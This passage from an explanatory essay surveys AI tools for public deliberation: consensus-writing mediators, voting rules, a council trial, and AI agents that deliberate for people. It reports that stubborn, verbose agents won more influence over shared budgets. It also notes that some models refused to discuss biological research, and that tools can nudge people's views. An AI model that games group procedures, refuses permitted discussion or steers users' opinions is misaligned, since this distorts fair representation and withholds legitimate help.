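5. The people rank these statements themselves. The same voting rule picks a winner, and each person privately writes a critique of it.
6. The machine drafts revised statements from the critiques and selects among them in the same way. The people rank the revisions, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

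Each round therefore contains two kinds of election. The simulated ballots in step 4 determine which statements people see, and people then vote for the winning statement. If the second model gets someone's opinion wrong, the group may never see a statement that this person would have liked.

### How five ballots choose a statement

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, identify the voting rule as the one that Markus Schulze devised. It compares the statements two at a time. Suppose that the machine has three candidates on the voting age:

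- A: lower it to 16 for all elections.
- B: lower it to 16 for local elections only.
- C: keep it at 18.

Two people rank them A > B > C, two rank them C > B > A, and one ranks them B > A > C.

| Contest | People who prefer the first | People who prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 3 | 2 |
| B against C | 3 | 2 |
| A against C | 3 | 2 |

B wins both of its contests, so it becomes the group's statement, although only one person ranked it first. Counting only first choices would have put B last, behind A and C with two each. The common form of ranked-choice voting, which eliminates the weakest candidate and transfers its votes, would have removed B first and passed its one ballot to A, which would have won 3–2. The Schulze rule suits a mediator because it can select a compromise that most people prefer to the alternatives, even if few rank it first.

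Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose seven people vote, and A beats B 5–2, B beats C 5–2, and C beats A 4–3. The Schulze rule also counts indirect wins, and a chain of wins has the strength of the weakest win in it. A beats C through B with a strength of 5, while C beats A directly with a strength of 4. A also beats B directly with a strength of 5, while B beats A only through C, with a strength of 4, so A wins.

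The Schulze rule also keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote. A language model asked for many drafts will produce several that say almost the same thing. If only first choices counted, supporters would divide their votes among these drafts, and a statement could lose because of its near-copies.

Bakker and colleagues built the machine's forerunner in 2022, also by training a language model to write a consensus statement for a particular group. Fish and colleagues say it scored statements with a social welfare function, a formula that combines individuals' predicted ratings into one score for the group. A ranking requires less information, because nobody has to decide whether one person's strong dislike outweighs two people's mild approval.

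### What the experiments found

In all, 5,734 adults in the UK took part. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer (about 126 words versus 105), and people rated longer statements more highly, but the machine's statements still received stronger endorsement when the team controlled for length.

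This is a modest lead over amateurs. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the mediators weren't professionals, and they consider speed and scale more important than any superhuman skill: the machine took seconds, while the humans needed several minutes. A separate panel of 155 judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. It found no difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. (The article's one-page summary does claim an advantage in "perceived fairness". It may be referring to the judges' finding that the machine's statements were less likely to express only the writer's opinion.)

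Participants' critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, participants preferred the revised statement to the first winner between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred whichever statement came later, so the team ran another experiment in which people compared statements that took account of their critiques with statements that ignored them. People still preferred the ones that took account of their critiques. The critiques also increased the minority's influence on the statements. The team converted the texts to numbers and measured where each statement lay between the two sides. The minority's weight was 0.29 in the first statements, equal to its average share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones.

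The team measured division by the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. One person joining the majority in a 3–2 group adds 40 points, so one such switch in every five groups would produce the whole increase. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In most rounds, though, people reported that their view hadn't changed.

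In another 75 groups, people rated one another's opinions instead of the machine's statements, and their agreement didn't increase, so reading other people's opinions was apparently not enough to bring them closer. But in the earlier experiment, groups that preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's converged in much the same way. That analysis was exploratory and deserves some caution, but it suggests that people move closer when they are offered a common text, whether a person or a computer wrote it. The machine's contribution would then be to make such texts easier to produce.

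### A virtual citizens' assembly

The team also tried the machine with 200 people selected to mirror the UK population. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, chose them. The participants met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in spring 2023 and discussed nine questions on topics including immigration, Brexit and the minimum wage. Agreement within the groups rose, as it had before.

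Every group discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them there was some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction. The proportion agreeing that the country should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence for the other three shifts, on national pride, the minimum wage and net zero, was weaker. Views on Brexit didn't move. The team found no sign that slanted statements had caused these changes. But everyone in the assembly used the machine, so the trial can't show how opinions would have moved with human facilitators or with no statements at all.

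The name "virtual citizens' assembly" is generous, because participants heard no experts, had no fact-finding phase and spent only three hours on nine subjects. The Irish assembly spent six weekends on drugs alone. Tessler and colleagues say that the machine doesn't check facts, keep people on topic or moderate what they write, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. They would place it inside a larger process that handles these tasks. They also note that participants lose body language and the chance to get to know one another. Their experiments involved only British people, in groups of no more than five. A newer language model could read a thousand opinions at once, so the method could "in theory" serve much larger groups, but they didn't test this.

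Enríquez and colleagues cite the Habermas Machine as a system that identifies areas of agreement, although by their own definition it generates consensus statements. I think the definition is too strict if people can really refuse the machine's statements, and in the Habermas Machine experiments they partly could. Participants rated each statement, criticised it and voted, but the process had no step for writing their own, and their last choice was between two texts the machine had written.

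### Five statements instead of one

On some questions people disagree, and a single statement would hide that. Fish and colleagues summarise a population's opinions in several statements, each meant to express the full view of one part of the population. They call the general approach generative social choice, because it combines social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, with a model that can generate options nobody had listed in advance. The 2016 Brexit referendum, by contrast, offered only two options, so voters couldn't choose a compromise that more people might have supported.

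The procedure uses two kinds of language model query. In a *discriminative* query, the model predicts how well a statement captures a person's view, based on what that person has written. In a *generative* query, the model is given a group of people and a number $r$, and is asked for the statement that the group's $r$-th most satisfied member would rate as highly as possible. If $r$ is 1, the statement only has to suit one person, but if $r$ is the size of the group, it has to suit even the least satisfied member, and the result is a lowest common denominator.

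With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The first step is to find the statement that some group of 20 would rate as highly as possible. The procedure assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it best, sets them aside, and repeats with the remaining 80, then 60, 40 and 20.

This produces a guarantee that the authors call balanced justified representation. Let $n$ be the number of people, $k$ the number of statements, $u_i(\alpha)$ the rating that person $i$ would give statement $\alpha$, and $\omega(i)$ the statement assigned to that person. The guarantee rules out any group $S$, statement $\alpha$ and threshold $\theta$ for which

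$$|S|\ge \frac{n}{k}\quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\alpha)\ge\theta>u_i(\omega(i))\ \text{ for every } i\in S.$$

Suppose that 20 of the 100 people would all give 6 out of 7 to a statement that chatbots should never adapt to a user's politics. Since $100/5=20$, this group is large enough to be entitled to one of the five statements. The model could write that statement in the first round, so whatever it writes instead must get at least a 6 from each of the 20 people who receive it. If any of those people belong to the group, the guarantee holds. If none do, the group is still intact in the next round and the same reasoning applies. If four rounds pass without including any of its members, the other 80 people have received their statements and only the group is left, so its members must all give the fifth statement at least a 6.

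The guarantee protects at least one member of the group, but not necessarily all 20. The first round could remove one of them, leaving 19, too few to have a claim of their own. A group that starts with only 19 people also has no claim, unless the organisers ask for more statements.

Fish and colleagues tested the procedure on the question of how far chatbots should adapt to their users, with a grant from OpenAI's programme for democratic inputs. They collected written opinions from 100 US residents, produced five statements, and asked a fresh sample of 100 to judge them. They then matched each statement to an equal-sized group from the second sample. Of these people, 75% said their statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18% said "mostly". In a later study on abortion policy, 84 of 100 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. These figures are high, especially for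 abortion, but they depend partly on matching each person well to one of five statements. Five sensible statements from another source might also have done well.

The proof also assumes that the model answers every query perfectly. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also titled *Generative Social Choice*, study what happens when it doesn't. They prove that if predicted ratings can be wrong by up to $\beta$ points and the model's drafts can fall short of the best possible statement by up to $\delta$ points, no procedure can guarantee a shortfall smaller than $2\beta+\delta$. If $\beta$ is half a point and $\delta$ is one point, a group that deserves a 6 might get only a 4.

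Large groups are another difficulty. Fish and colleagues prove that, for 100 people and five statements, no procedure can give the guarantee if the model can consider only 16 people at a time. For a million people, the equivalent number is 160,000. If each person wrote 65 words, the average in the Habermas Machine experiments, a single query covering that many people would contain over ten million words. Random sampling can avoid this problem, but only if people's preferences have a fairly simple structure.

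A slate of five statements makes it harder to claim that the public wants only one thing, but it doesn't settle what a developer should do. If a fifth of the public wants chatbots never to adapt to a user's politics and another fifth wants them to adapt to everything, somebody must still choose a rule, find a compromise or give users a setting.

### From a dialogue to a policy

Konya and colleagues went as far as producing a finished policy, using a tool that falls mostly on the discovery side of Enríquez and colleagues' line. GPT-4 drafted clauses from the answers with the broadest agreement. The software then searched for the participant's answer most closely related to each clause and estimated how well that answer justified it. Clauses with weak support ranked lower in the list from which the facilitators chose. This is a useful safeguard against a model inventing policy, because a reader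 can trace a clause back to something a person wrote.

Agreement with separate answers doesn't show whether those answers are compatible. When the team asked how an AI should handle vaccine questions on which doctors disagree, an estimated 55% of participants agreed with each of several incompatible answers. These included relying heavily on official health bodies, giving well-known facts from both sides, and avoiding the subject altogether. Other answers had broader support, and some of the similarity in support may come from the way the software estimated missing votes. But people also readily agree with two conflicting proposals when they see them one at a time, whereas a group discussing them together would probably have noticed the conflict.

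The second group of participants commented on the draft and gave reasons for and against supporting it. The facilitators revised the policy to meet the objections and collected the most widely shared reasons on both sides in a "citizens' statement". In the final votes, support was at least 70% in every group the team measured by age, sex, religion, race, education or party. GPT-4 compared the clauses with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found no conflicts, but it judged most of the pairs neutral, so this wasn't a demanding test.

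Konya and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say that people could criticise and improve every part of every step. They still need a way to recruit participants who represent the whole world, and objective measures of whether a policy is good.

In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, a more ambitious paper from the same year, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose using such methods to align governments and powerful AI with "the will of humanity". They suggest that better AI could improve the deliberation, which could in turn guide the AI. They take no position on which formula should be used to combine billions of people's preferences, though the choice can change the result. In the voting-age example, the same five ballots produced B under one formula and A under another.

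### Camden tries it with residents

Most of this evidence comes from researchers testing their own tools on paid volunteers. The Waves trial in Camden, which Demos led and Google.org funded, allowed a local authority to use several tools on a real question. Camden Council (2025) announced at the launch that it would "use the power of AI" to let thousands of residents shape decisions about social care. The trial ended in March 2026, and Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) is an unusually frank report on the process.

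In the first phase, over 1,200 residents used Remesh, the platform behind Konya and colleagues' work, to write down what would matter most to them if they needed care. They spent 11 minutes on average. The council decided not to use Remesh's estimates of the missing votes because it couldn't resolve its technical questions with the provider. The council's own staff analysed the answers and grouped them into ten themes.

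Of the 50 people selected by lottery, 41 went on to deliberate, hearing from experts and holding discussions online. Some discussions used PSi, an audio platform intended to let small groups run themselves. Demos reported that between 83% and 93% of participants felt they had opportunities to share their ideas in these sessions, but its organiser heard long silences and thought that "the jury's still out" on doing without facilitators. Camden Council judged the format not fit for its purpose, because sessions still needed some human facilitation and staff had to check the AI analysis by hand. With 71 ideas to rank, the platform cut discussions to ten minutes, and participants may never have discussed some of the ideas.

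The panel also had KnowMore, an AI tool that answered questions from a fixed set of trusted documents. Hardly anyone used it. Some said they didn't have time, some didn't find it useful, and others hadn't thought of it. Yet a tool of this kind could have helped the panel. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), a paper for its cabinet, reports that most of the ideas residents proposed were things the council already did.

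In a third phase, over 550 residents commented on the findings so far. Thirty of the panel then returned for 12 hours of discussion, this time only on Zoom. They drafted, revised and voted on expectations of the council, central government, care workers, communities and individuals. Each set received between 83% and 97% support, above the 73% threshold the panel had chosen for consensus. In a survey afterwards, 93% of participants said the results fairly reflected the discussion.

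The most successful part of the trial used video calls, expert speakers and human facilitators. Camden Council says technology alone doesn't guarantee scale, and it credits outreach through local organisations for the turnout. It prefers in-person or hybrid meetings to fully digital ones, although some residents said they could take part only because the meetings were online. The delivery budget was £31,500, excluding the time of council and Demos staff, who did much of the work the tools were meant to spare them.

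The trial shows how much can go wrong when an ordinary public body tries to use what worked in an experiment. It doesn't show that AI can't help, because it was a single trial of a few early products, and the council barely used some of the features. Residents also had a fairly limited say. They decided what to ask for, but in the paper the cabinet was invited to note their expectations, not to adopt them.

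### Why not let the machine finish the job?

Enríquez and colleagues argue that reaching agreement is only part of the purpose of deliberation, which is a reason to keep asking people even if a model can already draft a statement that most of them endorse. People who have to justify their views to others learn about the subject, come to understand their opponents and sometimes change their minds. If a system produced the same agreement without them, they would miss all of this and might feel little obligation to accept the result.

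They also worry that people who let a model form their opinions may become worse at forming their own, and that a model that helps someone express a view can also push them towards a different one. They therefore want people to check what a model writes, to see several options instead of a single recommendation, and to be able to take part without AI. They would judge a tool by the quality of the discussion rather than by user satisfaction, because users often like a chatbot that flatters their existing opinions.

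Some critics think even this gives software too large a role. *Computation and Deliberation*, a response to the Habermas Machine in Communications of the ACM, accepts the experimental findings but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. In Camden, Demos found that participants needed to see one another on video at the start to form relationships, and several would have preferred to keep their cameras on throughout. Enríquez and colleagues concede that meeting in person is still the gold standard, but they point out that it can't include whole populations. Without an online discussion, most people would have no discussion at all.

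That is a good reply, but it depends on the tools working outside the laboratory. Enríquez and colleagues claim only that the evidence shows components can work in well-designed settings, not that they already work reliably wherever people use them.

Even tools that worked perfectly would take up a lot of participants' time. A round with the Habermas Machine takes about 15 minutes per question. At that rate, the 75 principles of the American public's constitution would take each person nearly 19 hours, before any briefing, and a developer's specification contains far more than 75 decisions. Enríquez and colleagues accept this because they think that hurrying people's efforts to understand one another would make those efforts less valuable. Others conclude that if people don't have the time, software should deliberate and vote for them.

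## AI representatives deliberate and decide on people's behalf

Even if every member of the public spent 19 hours deliberating on 75 principles, those principles would not settle most of a chatbot's value judgements. Users ask for jokes about religious groups, opinions on abortion and help with things that are legal but unkind, and reasonable people would disagree about how to answer many of these requests. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time, suggested in *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023) that language models could learn to imitate people deliberating about such questions and then deliberate in their place. Other researchers have since built AI representatives that each speak, bargain or vote for a particular person.

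### Why hand over the aggregation?

A public can write a constitution, but someone or something then has to apply it to every example in the training data. In Anthropic's project a grading model did this, and nobody asked the participants what "most acceptable" meant for a particular pair of answers. Leike points out that real minipublics cost far too much for a developer to hold one for each of millions of value questions. For most of these questions, then, a simulated public would replace a model that applies a text by itself, or a few employees who write a content policy, rather than a real public. Leike also fears that if nobody sets up a process, commercial incentives will determine the answers.

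Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a Google DeepMind study, that some choices depend on information that companies and governments can't readily share. For example, a developer might discover that its model can help with a new kind of cyberattack and have to decide how strictly to block related requests. Explaining the attack to a hundred randomly chosen citizens might spread knowledge of how to carry it out. An AI representative could read the details, argue from what a citizen had told it about their priorities, and pass on only the conclusion, but citizens would have to trust an argument they weren't allowed to read. On subjects that are technical but not secret, a representative could spare people weeks of training.

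Assemblies are also slow. Even Oregon's citizens' assembly on recovery from COVID-19, which was organised unusually quickly, met in July and August 2020, months after the virus reached the state. Leike wants simulations to give preliminary answers within minutes. He estimated in 2023 that producing text with gpt-3.5-turbo, a cheap OpenAI model, cost about 200 times less than paying very fast typists the US minimum wage. But he warns that hard questions may need long and expensive simulations.

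Leike says people should always take part in important decisions, through real minipublics or other democratic bodies. He offers his proposal as a much cheaper approximation of these, not a replacement. This limit fits well with the argument from sheer numbers but badly with the argument from secrecy, since decisions that involve secret information are often important.

### Simulating a minipublic

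The proposal covers only what a group has to decide together, such as what people may use an AI for and how it behaves by default. Within those limits, users could still adapt a model to their own values. It has four steps:

1. Collect value questions. Paid workers go through chatbot conversations and flag controversial subjects, grey areas of the content policy, and default behaviour that people might dispute. They leave out maths problems and plain questions of fact.
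2. Record people deliberating. People of varied backgrounds discuss the questions. AI assistants research the facts and write a briefing that is as neutral as possible, which lets people concentrate on values.
3. Train a model to imitate them. Each participant writes a page or two about what shaped their views, such as their upbringing, politics and firm moral beliefs. The developer then trains a language model to reproduce what each person said and decided, given that text.
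4. Simulate and aggregate. For a new question, copies of the model deliberate, each with a different background, and a further procedure combines their views into one answer.

Leike prefers a personal account to a list of demographic traits because people of the same age, sex and region often disagree. A forum post, *Democratic AI constitution round robin debate and synthesis*, uses a cruder approach, instructing language models to speak for whole groups, such as liberals and environmentalists. When a question is unrelated to the environment, a model playing "environmentalists" can only rely on a stereotype.

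Leike imagines a button beside every ChatGPT reply that lets the user contest it. Pressing it would start a simulated minipublic on whether the reply was appropriate, and the user could read the whole discussion and join in. If the simulated group disagreed with the reply, the case could go to human reviewers and then into ChatGPT's training, or the user could keep the matter private and discard the result. Leike wants anyone to be able to challenge a value judgement without giving more weight to the people who push their values hardest. The button would achieve this within each case, because the simulated group decides. But users who complain a lot would still choose most of the cases, and so have more influence over which subjects reach the training data.

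### Is the imitation any good?

Leike considers three measures of success. The easiest is validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts people's exact words in deliberations left out of its training data. He doesn't find it very informative, because people's exact words matter less than the values behind them. A developer could also ask the people whose deliberations were recorded how well the model represents them and their way of deliberating. The measure closest to what Leike cares about is whether simulated minipublics reach the same decisions as real ones, but each test requires a real minipublic.

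Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea to define good representation in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, first presented in 2023. They argue that a representative should lead to an outcome worth as much to the people concerned as if the person represented had taken part themselves. In their view, requiring an exact copy of a person's behaviour is too strict, because many differences in wording don't matter, while comparing contributions one at a time is too lenient, because small errors can grow over several rounds of discussion.

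Let $\pi^*$ stand for how the people in a group would really behave, $\tilde\pi$ for how the group behaves once AI representatives replace some or all of them, and $\tau$ for the procedure that turns contributions into an outcome $\omega$. If $Q$ gives the value of an outcome to each person, the representatives' error is

$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*,\tau}\big[Q(\omega)\big],\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi,\tau}\big[Q(\omega)\big]\Big),$$

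where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance between the two sets of expected values. The maximum makes this demanding, because a representative must do well even under the procedure and the valuation that expose its mistakes most.

To test the idea, the team used 1,662 discussions in which 2,290 people in the UK, in groups of three to five, had used an AI mediator. It trained models to write a participant's critique of the mediator's draft from the question, the draft and that participant's opinion. In a discussion of a wealth tax, for example, one participant had objected that a severe tax would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model produced nearly the same objection, while the smaller one produced only approval of the draft.

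When the trained models' critiques replaced those of one participant or all participants, estimated agreement with the revised statement fell little or not at all. Models without this training did significantly worse. However, another model produced these estimates, and Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that only people's own endorsement can establish that a representative is faithful. People also still wrote the opinions themselves, which is the step where a representative could do the most damage.

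Replacing a single critique made little difference to the group's statement, even when a poor model wrote the replacement. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques. But if a procedure gives no weight to someone's input, a bad representative gets that person the same outcome as a good one. The definition avoids this problem by covering many procedures, but the experiment used only one.

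Other work has tested whether models can predict people's choices. In 2019 César Hidalgo proposed giving every citizen a digital twin to take part in politics for them, which he called augmented democracy. In 2024 Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested language models in this role. According to Anthis and colleagues, the models predicted a person's policy choices more accurately than that person's political orientation did. This is encouraging, but political orientation is a fairly crude guide to someone's view of any one policy.

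### Counting votes that nobody cast

Even perfect imitations of people would disagree, and Leike considers several ways to combine their views. The simulated people could debate until they reach a compromise, perhaps one that no human had thought of. A developer could make them more willing to compromise than real people are, but Leike notes that this would make them less faithful representatives. The simulated people could also read the debate and then hold an ordinary vote, with or without ranking the options, though such votes tend to neglect minorities with strong views.

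Quadratic voting gives such minorities more weight. Each person has a budget of credits, and casting $v$ votes on a question costs $v^2$ credits, so one vote costs 1 credit and three votes cost 9. Suppose six simulated people mildly want a chatbot to tell jokes about disability and spend 1 credit each, while three others strongly object and spend 9 each. An ordinary vote would allow the jokes by six to three, but a quadratic vote would reject them by nine to six.

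Real voters have an incentive to trade votes secretly, which makes the system hard to run, but whoever runs a simulation can prevent trading. The simulation still has to represent accurately how strongly people feel, and a two-page account of somebody's life may not show how much they care about a particular kind of joke.

A simulated minipublic also has an advantage over an assembly because organisers can repeat it. Leike would run the same question with different participants and voting rules to see whether the answer changes. Ireland couldn't hold its drugs assembly many times to find out how much the result depended on which 99 people took part. But repetition won't reveal an error that every copy of the model shares.

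### The drawbacks Leike concedes

Most people would not take part directly in a simulated minipublic. In a real lottery anyone might be invited, but here the people recorded in the second step would strongly influence every later answer. Leike thinks the simulation could still represent others indirectly, and that anyone could write up their own background and see how including them would have changed the result. He also warns that language models absorb stereotypes from their training data, and that imitation will always be less reliable for very unusual views. In 2023 he thought it technically difficult to simulate people learning about a new subject and changing their minds, though such learning and changes of mind are much of the purpose of deliberation.

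The result depends so heavily on aggregation that a bad method could spoil the whole process. A democratic procedure can also produce a silly result, as in 2016, when voters in a British online poll chose the name Boaty McBoatface for a research ship. If a simulated minipublic makes a bad decision, people can read the discussion and adjust the system, but they can't hold anyone responsible, because no person made the decision. Leike himself sees a warning sign in using technology to solve a social problem that technology created.

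Leike describes the proposal as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition, an older idea in AI alignment that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. To achieve this, the simulated people would have to become wiser than the originals. But education often changes people's values, so a much better-informed copy might no longer speak for the original. Leike would wait for real people to change their minds and then record them again, and he accepts that this would limit moral progress to human speed.

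### Representatives for people who are away

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users while the users do something else. Each agent represents a living user who can correct it, whereas Leike's model imitates a sample of people. The agent first interviews its user and keeps notes in a memory file. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those it judges it has enough notes for. It writes an opinion for the user, proposes a group statement if it finds an important position missing, and ranks all the statements. The website then selects a winner using the Schulze rule, as the Habermas Machine does.

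Agents can arrive at any time, so a new statement often appears after others have submitted their rankings. The software puts the new statement in the middle of each agent's existing ranking until that agent next checks in, so someone who would hate the statement temporarily counts as lukewarm about it. Low and colleagues call the result "lazy consensus" because the winner can change whenever anyone adds a statement or edits a ranking.

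Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions and rankings, or withdraw an opinion. This only helps if they notice a mistake, so a weekly email shows each user one recent action that a language model flags as especially likely to misrepresent them. The model compares the action with the agent's notes, so it can detect when an agent contradicts its notes but not when the notes are wrong or out of date.

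By the time of the report, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations, or about 15 opinions per agent. Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means that two texts are as similar as possible:

| How the opinion came about | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| The site's agent wrote it from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
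| An agent that the user ran elsewhere wrote it | 0.747 | 107 |
| The agent first interviewed the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions based on longer notes were no more distinctive and, if anything, slightly more similar. Only 33 opinions were based on topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may already have more unusual views. Still, the comparison suggests that general notes about a person aren't enough for an agent to work out what that person thinks of a new question. A topic interview seems to help, but it takes up the time that Habermolt was supposed to save.

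The team also compared Habermolt's procedure with nine other ways of writing a group statement, using ten deliberations. No method was best at producing statements that both represented the agents and gave a policymaker something to act on. Two language models judged the statements, so the test doesn't show which ones the users would have preferred.

### What gives an agent influence

Anthis and colleagues have run the largest of these experiments. They developed their AI representatives, which they call "pluralistic agents", with simulated people. A language model had written these people's life stories to match US demographics. In the first 1,000 deliberations, the agents wrote rules for swarms of AI agents that work together with little supervision. They agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest point the researchers allowed. The simulated people found the rule they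 most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies, but also in 69% of other groups' policies. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required human approval for some actions. Only 35 included a more original idea, protecting agents from punishment when they report problems.

The researchers then chose a task in which agents couldn't give everyone what they wanted. Each group had to divide a budget among four priorities, for example detecting deepfakes, teaching people to spot them, punishing those who post them, and removing them on request. Each agent asked the person it represented how to divide the money, followed by two further questions. Five agents then discussed the budget under aliases, each sending one message per round. After every round, another model, the Policy Writer, drafted a budget based on the discussion.

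The agents had instructions to attribute views to the person they represented and never to invent any. They could adjust their position if the discussion undermined that person's reasons. But they couldn't accept or reject a proposal, and there was no vote. The Policy Writer's last draft was the result, so a single model combined all the agents' views, without a rule that participants could check.

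The researchers started 6,000 discussions and kept 5,947, after losing 53 because models refused to discuss biological research. They measured an agent's influence by how close the final budget came to the one its person had wanted. If $p_i$ is the share the person wanted for priority $i$ and $g_i$ is the share it received, then

$$\text{similarity}=100-\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{4}|p_i-g_i|.$$

Suppose someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and the group settled on 25% for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the similarity is 80, meaning the group allocated a fifth of the money differently from how this person wanted.

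A score of 80 overstates how much the agents helped, because a group will often give someone much of what they want without ever having heard of them. When the team repeated the experiment using only Google's Gemini models, the final budget had an average similarity of 75.0 to the wishes of each person in the group and 68.8 to those of people outside it. Having an agent in the discussion therefore raised a person's score by about six points.

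The researchers varied the instructions that the simulated people gave their agents, the speaking order and the underlying model. The Gemini-only experiment produced these effects:

| Change | Effect on similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten more words in each message | +0.36 |
| One step less cooperative, on a scale of 1 to 10 | +0.34 |
| Asking for the person's exact percentages | +2.45 |
| Asking for exaggerated percentages | +2.12 |
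| Speaking one place later in each round | +0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +1.28 |
| More analytical arguments | No significant effect |

An agent that writes 100 words per message instead of 5 gains about 3.4 points, and one that scores 1 for cooperation instead of 10 gains about 3.1. Each effect is small, but if the two simply add up, a long-winded and stubborn agent gains about as much as its person gained from having an agent in the group at all. Appealing to logic rather than emotion made no difference. Exaggeration worked no better than honesty, which is somewhat reassuring, and in the main experiment honest numbers worked significantly better.

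The main experiment used models from five companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than each of the others, and Mistral Large had less. People who could choose or pay for a better model might therefore get more of what they wanted. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving every agent a fixed number of messages, such as ten, to use at any point, but they haven't tested this. Language models also invented the people and their wishes, so these results show how agents move a shared draft towards a stated preference, but not how well they understand real people.

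### What 746 people thought of it

The team then recruited real people in the United States, with quotas for age, sex, race and political affiliation, and registered its hypotheses in advance. Each of the 746 people in the final analysis went through three processes in random order, each on a different subject:

- In direct discussion, the person joined four AI agents that played other members of the public, and the Policy Writer drafted a budget.
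- With an AI representative, the person gave an interview, and the agent then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents.
- With a single AI, the Policy Writer interviewed the person, read four interviews with simulated people, and wrote the budget by itself.

On a final scale of 1 to 10, people gave direct discussion an average of 7.6, the AI representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues emphasise two other figures, that AI representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction and 82% of the gap in fairness. These don't mean that 68% of people felt satisfied. The researchers took the improvement from a single AI to direct discussion as the whole gap and calculated how much of it the AI representative achieved. In standard deviations, a common unit for comparing different scales, the improvements over the single AI were:

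| Measure | AI representative | Direct discussion | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness, questionnaire after each process | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Liking the process, asked while it was under way | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Satisfaction, comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |

The last two percentages come from dividing the published improvements in the same way. The 68% is therefore the most favourable of three possible figures for satisfaction. On fairness, the difference between the AI representative and direct discussion wasn't statistically significant. The fairness questions covered, among other things, whether the process was free of bias and based on accurate information. Participants had little means of checking either, so their answers measure perceived legitimacy.

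The direct condition is also a weak stand-in for a citizens' assembly, because each participant was the only human in the discussion. One participant found it difficult to keep up with "the AI bots". When the researchers asked people to imagine a discussion with other humans instead, opinion was evenly split between preferring that and preferring an AI representative. Nobody in the study experienced human deliberation, so the 82% does not show that AI representatives seem nearly as fair.

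People generally said their agent had represented them accurately and hadn't said things they wouldn't say. Their ratings of its accuracy explained almost none of their preference for speaking themselves. Some comments suggest they missed having control. One person felt they had "no agency in the discussion", and another that their agent "was steamrolled". Participants whose agents were less cooperative had a weaker preference for speaking themselves. If users can adjust their agents, many will presumably make them stubborn, and the earlier experiment suggests that those users would benefit. Eighty percent of participants were also at least moderately concerned about manipulation.

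All three processes changed people's own preferences. On average, their preferred budgets moved by 15.4 points after direct discussion and 13.9 after watching an AI representative. People with an AI representative still had to watch the discussion, and the researchers asked for their reactions as it went on. The study therefore hardly tested the main expected benefit of AI representatives, which is that people don't have to be present. It also didn't test the argument from private information, since its topics, such as AI in schools, required no secrets or training. Anthis and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and recommend using such agents to amplify human participation, not to replace it.

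### Simulated minipublics as rehearsals

Simulations can also help real assemblies without deciding anything, which is what Jarrett and colleagues meant their digital representatives to do. An organiser choosing between two voting rules, or between groups of five and groups of ten, could try both on simulated participants before paying for the real event. A new facilitator could practise on a simulated group where one member dominates, see how the others respond to an interruption, and then restart the same discussion with a different approach, which isn't possible with people who remember the first attempt.

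Rehearsals could also make urgent consultations more useful. At the start of an epidemic, a health official could simulate a discussion of travel restrictions and quarantine in a few minutes, edit a short summary of it, and give real communities three days to respond. People often find it easier to criticise a draft than to answer an open question. But the draft will influence what they discuss, so the official should tell them it came from a simulation and invite objections that it leaves out.

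Organisers could likewise use simulated participants to look for arguments that a small or uniform group might miss. This works better for a classroom exercise than for a public decision, where organisers could use a simulated member of a marginalised community as an excuse not to invite a real one. Rehearsing with simulated people can also make a procedure look better than it is, because they don't get tired, misunderstand the ballot or leave early. Jarrett and colleagues therefore say that anyone who uses digital representatives to improve a procedure must evaluate the result with real people.

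## Keep the deciding human

Technical improvements would remove many of the doubts about AI representatives. A more accurate agent would misreport fewer opinions, and a better procedure could stop stubborn agents from getting more than their share. But some critics think even a flawless agent shouldn't decide for people, because much of the value of a democratic decision comes from people making it. Their reasons differ, and some also apply to AI mediators, even though mediators leave the final vote to people.

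### Parts of the procedure that matter in themselves

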